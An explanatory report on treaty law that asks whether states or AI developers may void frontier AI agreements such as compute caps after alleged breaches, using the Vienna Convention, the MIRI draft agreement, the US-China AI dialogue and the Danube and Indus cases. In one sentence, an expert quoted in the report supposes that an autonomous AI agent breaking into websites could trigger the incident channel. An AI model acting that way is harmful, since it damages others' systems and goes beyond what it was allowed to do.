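# Whether AI Developers or States Can Unilaterally Void Frontier AI Agreements After Alleged Breaches

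## Frontier AI agreements in force and proposed

A frontier AI agreement is a treaty, contract or pledge that limits or oversees the development or use of the most capable AI systems. Governments and AI companies have made a few, most of them voluntary, and researchers have drafted stricter ones modelled on arms control. All of them raise the old question of what one party may do when it believes another has breached the agreement but nobody independent has yet ruled on it.

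Suppose two states agree that nobody on their territory will train an AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer chip performs. The total used to train a model is its training compute. Two years later, the first state announces that a data centre in the second has kept three thousand AI chips busy for a month in a pattern that looks like training. The second state replies that the chips were only answering users' requests with an existing model. Without waiting for inspectors, the first state declares the agreement void and tells its developers that the cap no longer binds them.

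The case is hypothetical, because no treaty capping frontier AI development appears to be in force in late 2026. The United States and China, where most of that development happens, have agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents. Any account of what the first state's declaration would achieve therefore has to rely on draft texts, the general law of treaties and contracts, and the record of arms control. The answer depends first on what kind of instrument the two states signed.

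### Treaties, contracts and pledges

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most treaty rules, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. International organisations can also conclude treaties. A document's title matters little. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make one.

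A contract usually takes its force from national law, and courts or arbitrators enforce it. AI developers can make contracts with each other or with governments. A government's signature does not turn a contract into a treaty. In 1952, Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that Iran's oil concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the two governments. The court rejected this argument because Britain was not a party to the concession, which was only a contract between a state and a foreign company.

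Anyone, including states and companies, can make a political pledge, which creates no legal duty. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 made this clear by stating in the text that it could not be registered as a treaty. The White House Accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is a political pledge, and so are the commitments that followed the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace frontier development. A party that abandons a pledge may damage its reputation, but it has no legal obligation to end, so whether it was entitled to leave is a political question.

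Companies build nearly all frontier models, but they cannot end a treaty between states because they are not parties to it. A treaty's training cap would bind a developer through domestic law, such as a statute or a licence condition. If the developer became convinced that a foreign rival was cheating, it could give its evidence to its government and press for a response. It could also challenge the statute in court. Announcing that the cap had lapsed would have no legal effect, and a training run that exceeded the cap would still be illegal. If a statute imposes the cap, the statute would normally remain in force until the legislature repealed it, even if the government left the treaty.

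However, if a treaty obliges each state to prevent prohibited training by anyone within its jurisdiction, a state that lets a private laboratory carry out such training breaches the treaty itself. In the opening case, the second state could not avoid responsibility merely by showing that a private firm owned the chips.

One treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on training compute. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. It was to enter into force after five signatories, including at least three Council members, had ratified it.

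### What the United States and China have agreed

Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the pre-summit talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on a channel for AI incidents, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up both a standing dialogue and the channel.

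Each government published its own account of what they had agreed, and the wording differs. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange to take place by November, while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but most researchers use it more narrowly to mean a system that far exceeds human ability. That difference does no harm in a statement about holding talks, but in a binding text it would determine which systems were covered.

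Neither passage limits what anyone may build. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the channel is for communicating about incidents. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government would have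 to report a break-in that did no damage under Triolo's test, but probably not under Chan's. Until the two governments agree on a threshold, they have no standard for judging an accusation that one of them failed to report an incident.

Both governments also publicly limited their expectations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Chinese foreign ministry wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral talks alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

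In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue was under way and that Washington had established it at Trump's direction. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. Neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the dialogue that month.

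The Shenzhen meeting did produce something that sounds more like a rule. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Treasury secretary described an understanding between the two presidents that people must stay involved when armed forces use AI. The US government broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xi's reported words were more general. He asked for closer coordination so that AI would always remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), which reports no comment from him on military decisions.

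The lack of a written text does not settle whether the Shenzhen understanding is legally binding. The Vienna Convention does not affect the legal force of unwritten agreements, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court, held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given to a Danish diplomat. The judges in that case could read the minister's own note of what he had said. For Shenzhen, the public has only Bessent's account, and he has described the understanding in different ways. At one point he spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", and at another of "no major military operation" starting without a person involved. An automated system that picks a single target in a small skirmish might break the first version but would comply with the second. Unless Beijing confirms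 specific wording, the understanding looks like a vague pledge.

Trump went a little further on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or timetable. He had also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in a summit speech quoted by VOA. Neither government seems to have published anything more definite by the end of November.

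So either government could stop attending the dialogue at any time without breaking any obligation that anyone has identified. A cap that a state could violate exists only in proposals.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The paper sets out a model agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No state has adopted the draft. It is the most useful worked text for this report because it has articles, numbers and institutions, many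 of them borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, against which to examine what a party could do.

The proposal is based on the belief that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. It argues that even a reader who puts the chance at only 10 per cent should want a halt. It also acknowledges that under a halt the world would forgo some benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets.

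The draft's central rule prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. These limits are low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would prohibit a repeat of either run. People could keep using existing models.

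The H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated peak in 16-bit arithmetic. A large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, and at this rate a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. If the three thousand chips in the opening case were H100s and were training a model, they would have performed roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP in their month, three times the limit. If they were serving users, the same number of operations would not have counted towards the limit. The accusation therefore depends on what the chips were doing, which cannot be determined from their number.

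The draft sets low thresholds because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous system would need. Algorithms also improve, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP some years from now would probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. The draft therefore allows the thresholds to be changed after the agreement takes effect.

Two institutions would run it. An Executive Council governs, with the United States and China as its initial members, and can admit others. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training runs and updates the technical definitions day to day. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft from May 2026, the Council acts only by unanimity, so the United States and China can each block any decision. The Council appoints the technical body's Director-General and can veto the body's decisions. The Director-General may change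 a key threshold in an emergency, but the change lasts at most thirty days unless the Council approves it. A training run in the monitored band needs the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the technical body can pause it.

The May guide gives the same two thresholds and the same two institutions as the November text. It also lists a ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP and a requirement that any cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent be moved into a monitored facility. By the arithmetic above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the prohibited level, so a serious violation on such a small cluster is unlikely. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks, entering the range where the draft requires a report, without having to be in a monitored facility. For runs of that size, the system would depend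 heavily on chip owners being honest.

States would bear the duties. Each promises not to conduct prohibited training or permit it within its jurisdiction. An American or Chinese company would therefore be subject to the cap under its own country's law and would have no seat at the Council. Other articles of the draft cover inspections, disputes, the use of force and withdrawal.

Scher and colleagues also estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that is roughly right, a state that kept to the cap while its rival secretly broke it could lose its lead within half a year. Every week spent establishing the facts would use up some of that time, so a party might not want to wait for any of those procedures. The same risk gives a state that merely wants to resume training a good reason to sound alarmed.

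The authors do not expect governments to sign such an agreement soon, writing that the political will does not yet exist. The May guide proposes to approach it in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of major training runs, before negotiating limits that each could verify. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the secure channels in the second stage, but its published wording does not mention notice of training runs. A White House that objects to "global governance" of AI is also unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres soon.

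## Voiding, terminating, suspending and leaving a treaty

In the opening case, the first state calls the training cap void because it believes the second state has broken it. Under treaty law, however, a treaty is void because of a defect in the treaty itself or in a party's consent to it. A later breach at most gives the other side a ground for terminating the treaty, which ends its future obligations, or for suspending it, which stops performance for a time.

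Calling the treaty void would hurt the accusing state, because a void treaty never had legal force and so nobody can have broken it. If the treaty was void, the second state's training run above the cap in January violated nothing. If the treaty instead terminates in March, both states are free of the cap from then on, but the second state is still responsible for the January breach.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the rules. Under Article 42, a party can end, leave or suspend a treaty only on grounds in the treaty itself or in the convention.

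### Defects that make a treaty void

Articles 46 to 53 list the defects that can invalidate a treaty. A state may contest its consent if its representative lacked authority or took a bribe, if it was mistaken about an essential fact, or if another negotiating state deceived it. A treaty is void outright if someone coerced a state's representative into signing, if it was obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force, or if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, which is a rule that no treaty may override, such as the ban on genocide.

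Of the defects that can invalidate a treaty, fraud is the most like cheating. Suppose the second state handed over a false inventory of its AI chips during the negotiations, and the first state signed because of it. The first state could then argue that its consent was invalid. But if the second state was honest when it signed and hid a cluster two years later, it has broken a valid treaty.

A new government might prefer to argue that its predecessor had no power to sign. Article 46 makes this difficult, because the signing must have violated a national rule of fundamental importance, and the violation must have been obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. In 2002 Nigeria told the International Court of Justice that a 1975 maritime boundary agreement with Cameroon was invalid because Nigeria's ruling military council had never approved it. The court rejected this argument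 and ruled that the signature of Nigeria's head of state bound the country.

Coercion could matter more for AI treaties than for most others, because some proposals for halting AI development raise the possibility of using force against states that refuse to join. A government that signed only because others had threatened to bomb its data centres could call the treaty void if the threat violated the UN Charter.

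### Leaving without an accusation

A state can sometimes leave a treaty without alleging a breach. Under Article 54, it may withdraw as the treaty's own terms provide, or at any time if every other party consents. If the treaty has no exit clause, under Article 56 the state must show that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

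That would be hard to show for a cap on training compute. Arms control treaties usually have an exit clause, often for states whose supreme interests are at risk, so leaving it out would appear deliberate. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General's office replied that withdrawal did not appear possible unless all the other parties agreed, because the covenant has no exit clause.

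In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied how a treaty capping training compute should end. He recommends a right to withdraw, mainly because a state outside the treaty might become able to build frontier AI. If no such state existed, he would leave the right out. Without that right, a party that lost faith in the cap could rely on little except Article 56 or a rival's breach.

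### Article 60, paragraph by paragraph

Article 60 covers material breach, which paragraph 3 defines in two ways. One is a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Training a model above the cap would qualify, since the cap is the point of the treaty, while a late quarterly report probably would not. This definition depends on the provision's importance and does not separately require a large violation.

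The other kind of material breach is a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit. The accusing state can commit this breach itself. If the second state's chips really were only answering users, then the first state repudiated a treaty that nobody else had broken when it announced that the cap no longer binds its developers. The first state has then committed the material breach, and the second state may respond to it.

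Under paragraph 1, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending all or part of it. The treaty does not end automatically, and the injured state may instead keep it and demand compliance. If that state carries on as normal for long after learning of the breach, it may lose the right to terminate or suspend, because Article 45 treats such conduct as acquiescence. For example, a government could lose this right if its intelligence service found a secret cluster and watched it for a year.

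Once a third state joins, no party can terminate the treaty alone on account of a breach. The MIRI draft would reach that point as soon as its Council admitted a third member. Paragraph 2 offers three responses to a breach of a treaty with three or more parties:

- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either between themselves and the violator or for everyone.
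- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party except the violator may suspend the treaty "with respect to itself" if a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position.

Unanimity is hard to achieve. Finke assumes a treaty among China and the 32 members of NATO. All 32 would have to agree to suspend it collectively over a Chinese breach, so any one of them could block the suspension. If the accused state were a NATO member, China could block it.

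Paragraph 4 preserves whatever the treaty itself provides for a breach. Paragraph 5 keeps humanitarian treaties' protections for people in force despite a breach, so one army's mistreatment of prisoners does not release the other from the Geneva Conventions. The negotiators had the victims of war and reprisals in mind, so paragraph 5 would be hard to extend to a cap on arithmetic operations, though a government might argue that a treaty against human extinction also protects people.

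### Whether one breach changes every party's position

Most of what a state could do on its own therefore depends on whether a compute cap falls under the rule on radical change. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the convention, gave disarmament treaties as its example in its 1966 commentary, explaining that a breach by one party tends to undermine the whole regime. If ten states give up a weapon and one secretly keeps it, the other nine are less safe, and none of them can rearm against only the cheat.

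A compute cap is similar in many ways. Each state gives up military and economic advantages on the condition that its rivals do the same. If a rival carried out a secret training run, the leading state could lose its lead, and states further behind would face a more capable power than they had expected when they agreed to the cap.

The best argument on the other side starts from MIRI's own reason for wanting a halt, which is that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. If that is right, an illegal training run in one country does not make a run in another any safer, and each state's restraint would be worth at least as much after the breach as before it. The cap would resemble a ban on dumping poison in a shared lake, where one state's dumping gives its neighbours no reason to add more.

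But the rule is about each party's position "with respect to the further performance of its obligations". A state that keeps to the cap while a rival ignores it carries a different burden from the one it accepted, even if keeping to the cap is still wise. So a treaty based on a compute cap probably falls under the rule. The argument from extinction is a reason for governments not to use the right, or for negotiators to exclude it in the text. A treaty that only required states to report AI accidents would be a weaker candidate, because if one state failed to report, the others could continue reporting at little risk to themselves.

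### An example with three states

States A, B and C agree to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. They also promise to admit one another's inspectors and give notice of large training runs. The treaty has no clause on breach. A accuses B of exceeding the cap. If A is right, the options are as follows.

| Who acts | What it may do | Towards whom | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C together | Suspend or terminate all or part of the treaty | B only, or all three parties | Both agree |
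| A alone | Suspend all or part | B only | The breach specially affects A |
| A alone | Suspend all or part for itself | B and C | The breach radically changes every party's position |
| C alone | Suspend on the same two grounds as A | B only, or B and A | C meets the condition itself |

A would be specially affected if, for example, B had used the illegally trained model to attack A's banks. A could then stop sending B notices and turn B's inspectors away. Suspending the cap towards B would not help A, because any data centre in A that exceeded 10^24 FLOP would still breach A's obligation to C. To train a larger model lawfully, A would have to rely on the rule on radical change or get C's agreement.

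Under Article 72, suspension also releases both states from the suspended obligations towards each other, so if A turns B's inspectors away, B no longer has to admit A's. A would then lose its best means of finding out whether B had stopped, so it might do better to suspend the notices and keep the inspections.

C can join A, invoke the breach itself, or object. If it does nothing, the treaty continues between B and C, and both must still respect the cap. If C thinks the accusation is false, it can treat A's new training run as a material breach and invoke Article 60 against A, in which case each of the three would be relying on its own view of what B's chips had been doing.

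Even a lawful suspension leaves the treaty in existence, and Article 72 forbids acts that tend to obstruct its resumption. A compute cap is harder to resume than a duty to share data, because a state that trained a much larger model during the suspension would still have it afterwards. B could argue that A should not train such a model during a suspension unless A is ready to delete it or place it under inspection. No court seems to have decided a similar question.

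### Fundamental change of circumstances

A government that cannot prove a breach may argue that circumstances have changed. Under Article 62, the change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. If the argument succeeds, the state may terminate the treaty, withdraw from it or suspend it.

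Finke suggests a scenario in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have. A party would then have reason to leave, but the plea would probably fail. In a 1973 fisheries dispute between Britain and Iceland, the International Court required a change that made performance essentially different from what the parties had undertaken. Complying with the cap would become more dangerous, but a party would still have the same obligation to train nothing above 10^24 FLOP.

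The parties would also have trouble calling the event unforeseen, because anyone negotiating such a treaty would worry about states that stayed out. Better algorithms would also be hard to call unforeseen, since the MIRI draft already provides for them with adjustable thresholds. An express right to withdraw is therefore a better way to handle the risk of an outside competitor.

### Notice, objection and settlement

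Having a ground does not entitle a state to act on it at once. Articles 65 to 68 set out a procedure, which applies to claims of invalidity as well as to breach and changed circumstances:

1. The state notifies the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why.
2. It waits at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If nobody objects, it may go ahead.
3. If another party objects, they must seek a settlement by peaceful means, such as negotiation, mediation, arbitration or a court case.
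4. If they have found no solution twelve months after the objection, any of them may start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. The conciliators' report is due within a further year of the commission's formation and does not bind anyone. Only disputes about peremptory norms can go to the International Court at one party's request.

The final act must also be a formal document sent to the other parties, so a declaration at a press conference would not be enough. If the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has not signed the document, the other parties may ask for proof of authority. The state may revoke the notice or the final document at any time before it takes effect, so it can give notice to put pressure on a suspected violator and still change its mind.

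An accused state will nearly always object. If B objects on the last day of the three months and the parties then use all the time available, more than two years could pass before the conciliators report. If the three thousand chips in the opening case were training at the rate calculated earlier, they would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the first three months, nine times the cap. A rival's secret run may well count as a case of "special urgency", but that exception only shortens the waiting period, and B would keep its right to object.

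The convention does not settle what happens if the parties remain deadlocked. In 1966 the International Law Commission wrote that each government would then have to assess the situation and act in good faith. Under Article 65, a state that skipped the notice may still raise the breach later as a defence when another party demands performance. These gaps leave room for a state to act first and argue its case later. Separate rules determine whether it may meanwhile take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to bring a violator back into compliance.

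### The United States and other non-parties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is in force for 119 states. The United States signed it in 1970 but is not a party, because the Senate has never given its consent. China joined in 1997 with a reservation that excludes Article 66, which covers conciliation and the International Court of Justice. The convention governs only treaties between its parties, so a treaty between the United States and China capping compute would fall under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

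This makes little difference to the grounds for ending a treaty. In 1971 the International Court said the convention's rules on breach codified customary law in many respects, and the State Department regards many of the convention's provisions as customary law. In 2019 the United States suspended the INF Treaty, which banned certain land-based missiles, citing what it called Russia's material breach.

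It is less certain that the procedural rules are custom. In 1997, Hungary and Slovakia agreed before the International Court that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect custom. In 1998, however, the European Court of Justice held in a case about wine imports from Yugoslavia that the specific procedural requirements of Article 65 are not custom. An American government that wanted to suspend a compute cap would probably have to give notice and reasons and make an honest attempt to settle the dispute. It could fairly argue that it need not wait exactly three months, and nobody could take it to conciliation under Article 66.

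Negotiators can avoid much of this doubt by writing their own rules. They can set a shorter notice period, require a finding by inspectors before any party suspends the treaty, or give the decision to a council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states can collectively suspend the rights of a member that fails to correct a violation, as they did with Syria in 2021. Unless a sentence in the treaty makes such a procedure exclusive, the accuser may claim that it can still use Article 60 as well.

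A treaty's dispute clause also survives one party's claim that the treaty is suspended. After a hijacking in 1971, India closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft and argued that the aviation treaties between them had ended or were suspended. The International Court held in 1972 that such a claim could not by itself make the treaties' dispute clauses inoperative. Otherwise any state could escape a tribunal by declaring that the treaty no longer applied.

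### Hungary and the Danube dams

The leading judgment on a failed termination concerns a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of locks and power stations on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. As public opposition on environmental grounds grew in Hungary, the government suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began building a substitute that it could operate alone by diverting the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it would terminate the treaty six days later. Czechoslovakia dammed the river that October, and after the country split, Slovakia inherited the dispute.

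In 1997 the International Court held that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. It applied customary law, because both states had joined the Vienna Convention only after 1977. Hungary had offered five grounds:

- It pleaded necessity, because of the danger to the environment. The court replied that necessity may excuse a failure to perform but does not terminate a treaty.
- It claimed that performance had become impossible. The treaty gave the parties means to adjust the project, the court found, and Hungary's own failure to do the work had caused much of the difficulty.
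- It cited changed circumstances, including the end of communism, the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge. The court did not find these changes closely enough tied to the basis of the parties' consent, and the treaty had provisions for taking new knowledge into account.
- It argued that newer rules of environmental law prevented performance. The parties could apply those rules within the treaty, the court answered.
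- It accused Czechoslovakia of a material breach by building the substitute. The court found that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water in October, five months after Hungary's notice.

The finding on breach could apply in the same way to a treaty that caps AI training. A state that assembles enough chips for a prohibited training run has not yet exceeded the cap. Unless the treaty also limits chips, a rival that terminates at that point has acted too soon, as Hungary did. Hungary's own earlier breach had also led Czechoslovakia to build the substitute, and the court would not let Hungary benefit from the result. A court could likewise reject termination by a state that had itself exceeded the cap or kept inspectors out.

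The court found that Czechoslovakia had also acted unlawfully by diverting the river, but that breaches by both sides did not end the treaty. It told the parties to negotiate a way to carry out the treaty's aims in the existing circumstances. It did not order Hungary to build the Nagymaros dam that the treaty called for, and Hungary never has.

### India and the Indus waters

The most recent test began in April 2025. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water from three western rivers, where India may build certain hydroelectric plants. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day, India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance with immediate effect" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border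 terrorism, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) records. In a letter to Pakistan on 24 April, India also cited population growth and the need for clean energy, which it had already raised in requests to modify the treaty.

A five-member Court of Arbitration was already hearing a case under the treaty's own provisions, which Pakistan had requested in 2016 over the design of two Indian hydroelectric plants. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague acts as the tribunal's secretariat, so many news reports call the tribunal by that name. In June 2025 the tribunal decided unanimously that it could continue. According to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India’s IWT suspension*, it held that one party could not remove its authority by a decision made after the case had begun, whether or not India's step counted as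 a suspension.

The tribunal then held a three-day hearing on the treaty's status, which ended on 28 April 2026 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing*, 2026), and published its award on 31 August. Daily Pakistan's *Blow to India as Hague Court keeps Indus Waters Treaty fully alive* reports that the tribunal found no established meaning for "abeyance" in treaty law. The tribunal therefore asked what India had done in substance, and concluded that the word could only mean a unilateral suspension or termination, according to Ziegler's *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement* (2026). A government that declared a compute cap "void" or "paused" should likewise expect a tribunal to examine what it had done in substance.

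India did not take part, so the tribunal collected India's reasons from official letters and public statements. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) reviews each one. Sovereignty gave India no right to leave, because states must keep the agreements they make. The treaty gave India no such right either, because its terms keep it in force until the two governments replace or end it by another treaty.

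India's claims of breach failed for different reasons. Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate was not a violation, because the treaty did not require renegotiation and the correspondence showed some willingness to talk. Pakistan also did nothing wrong by objecting to Indian dams through the treaty's procedures. The tribunal took the allegation of terrorism seriously but held that, even if true, it would not be a material breach of a treaty that deals only with the use of the rivers. It also found no evidence that terrorism had stopped India from building its plants.

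The International Court said in the Danube case that only a material breach of the treaty itself allows a party to terminate it. Breaches of other obligations may justify other responses. If the United States and China agreed to a compute cap, a Chinese cyberattack or an American export ban would not release the other side from it unless the treaty covered such acts.

ThePrint reports that India's argument from changed circumstances included better dam technology and climate change as well as population and energy needs. The tribunal found that these changes were foreseeable, were not central to the parties' consent, or did not radically alter India's obligations. That reasoning would make it harder for a state to leave a compute cap on the grounds that algorithms had improved. Armed conflict did not justify India's position either, because the tribunal found that no such conflict existed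 at the time of the award and that a treaty of this type would continue through one. The tribunal also refused to treat the abeyance as a lawful countermeasure.

In a separate order, the tribunal barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels at the Ratle plant, one of the two in dispute, until 90 days after a neutral engineer rules on the design. The engineer is expected to rule in July 2027, according to *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026).

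India rejected all of this on the same day. Its foreign ministry called the tribunal "illegally constituted" and said its rulings would have "no effect on India's actions", according to The Indian Express' *‘No jurisdiction’: India rejects international court’s order on Indus Water Treaty* (2026). India maintains that the treaty does not allow a tribunal and a neutral engineer to consider the same questions at the same time, and that the World Bank broke the treaty by setting up the tribunal. The tribunal had rejected all of India's objections to its jurisdiction (Pratap, *The Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration between India and Pakistan*, 2026). ThePrint states that awards bind only when both sides accept the tribunal, but the Permanent Court of Arbitration described the June 2025 decision as binding.

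The award came sixteen months after India's announcement, even though the tribunal was already sitting and had heard the parties' earlier disputes. A state that wrongly suspended a compute cap for that long could train several generations of models before losing the case.

The award has not changed what India does. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026) describes the treaty as in force in law but increasingly dysfunctional in practice. On 2 November 2026 the chairman of Pakistan's senate repeated that Pakistan would treat any diversion of its share of the water as an act of war (Arab News, *Pakistan won't allow water to be used as 'instrument of geopolitical pressure'*, 2026). Later that month a Pakistani minister visiting New Delhi offered to discuss the treaty if India formally invited him to, but the Indian foreign ministry's spokesman, asked about the visit on 20 November, said India's position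 had seen "absolutely no change" (The New Indian Express, *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty*).

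## What would count as a breach

The Indus tribunal measured India's accusations against a treaty that set out what each state owed the other. The MIRI draft is the closest equivalent for a cap on AI training. Some violations of it would plainly be material breaches, but whether others qualified would depend on how a party counted its computing, or on whether a state is responsible for what a private company's software did.

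### From a late register to a secret project

The list below runs from the violation that does least to defeat the draft's purpose to the one that does most.

1. A late declaration. Each state must update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days. An accurate register that arrives on day 95 delays the inspectors but hides nothing.
2. A training run just over the limit. A run of 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP breaks the central rule, but the extra 2 per cent would hardly change what the model could do.
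3. An undeclared chip cluster. A state must declare any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. At the rate calculated earlier, twenty hidden H100s would need about four years to reach the cap and three thousand would need about ten days, so the seriousness depends on the size.
4. A refused inspection. Once the Executive Council calls a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, the host must give access within 24 hours. A refusal trains no model, but it removes the assurance that persuaded the other states to limit themselves.
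5. A secret project. Hidden chips, a run far above the cap and false declarations violate several essential provisions at once, and the concealment makes an innocent mistake hard to believe.

The International Law Commission (2001), in its commentary on state responsibility, wrote that several acts or omissions may together amount to one wrongful act. For example, four late registers in a row, each covering a period when chips changed hands, might be part of a secret project. A refusal to allow an inspection can also be hard to recognise. Under the draft, the inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, so the inspected state could reject every name while claiming to cooperate.

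The small overrun is awkward because, under treaty law, whether a breach is material depends on how important the violated provision is. A run 2 per cent over the cap therefore fits the definition of a material breach better than a hidden cluster of twenty chips does, though neither brings superintelligence noticeably closer. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes the overrun look even worse, because under its Article II the parties assume that any unauthorised development over the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence.

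The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Because nobody could predict a test's yield exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations, as FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* recounts. The United States added that it would check whether each breach was part of a wider attempt to evade the limit.

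An AI treaty could copy this tolerance but would need it less. A developer can count operations during a training run and stop at the limit, whereas nobody can stop a nuclear explosion at 150 kilotons. An honest overrun would more likely come from a disagreement about which operations count.

### Counting training compute

Scher and colleagues chose numerical limits partly to avoid arguments about wording, but the parties still have to agree on what to count, starting with the number format the chip uses. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and it calculates faster with fewer bits. The draft counts either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Six hundred H100s running for 29 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which is within the cap, but about twice as many in 8-bit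 arithmetic, which would exceed it. A rival that knew only the number of chips and days could not tell whether the cap had been exceeded.

Developers also train models in stages. Pre-training on a large body of data gives a model its general abilities, and post-training follows. Suppose a company pre-trains a new model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then does five post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. No run exceeds its own limit, but the total is 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP. Article IV of the draft prohibits "any training run" above the cap, which suggests that the company has complied. But the commentary describes the thresholds as covering the total operations used to train an AI, and on that reading the company is over the limit.

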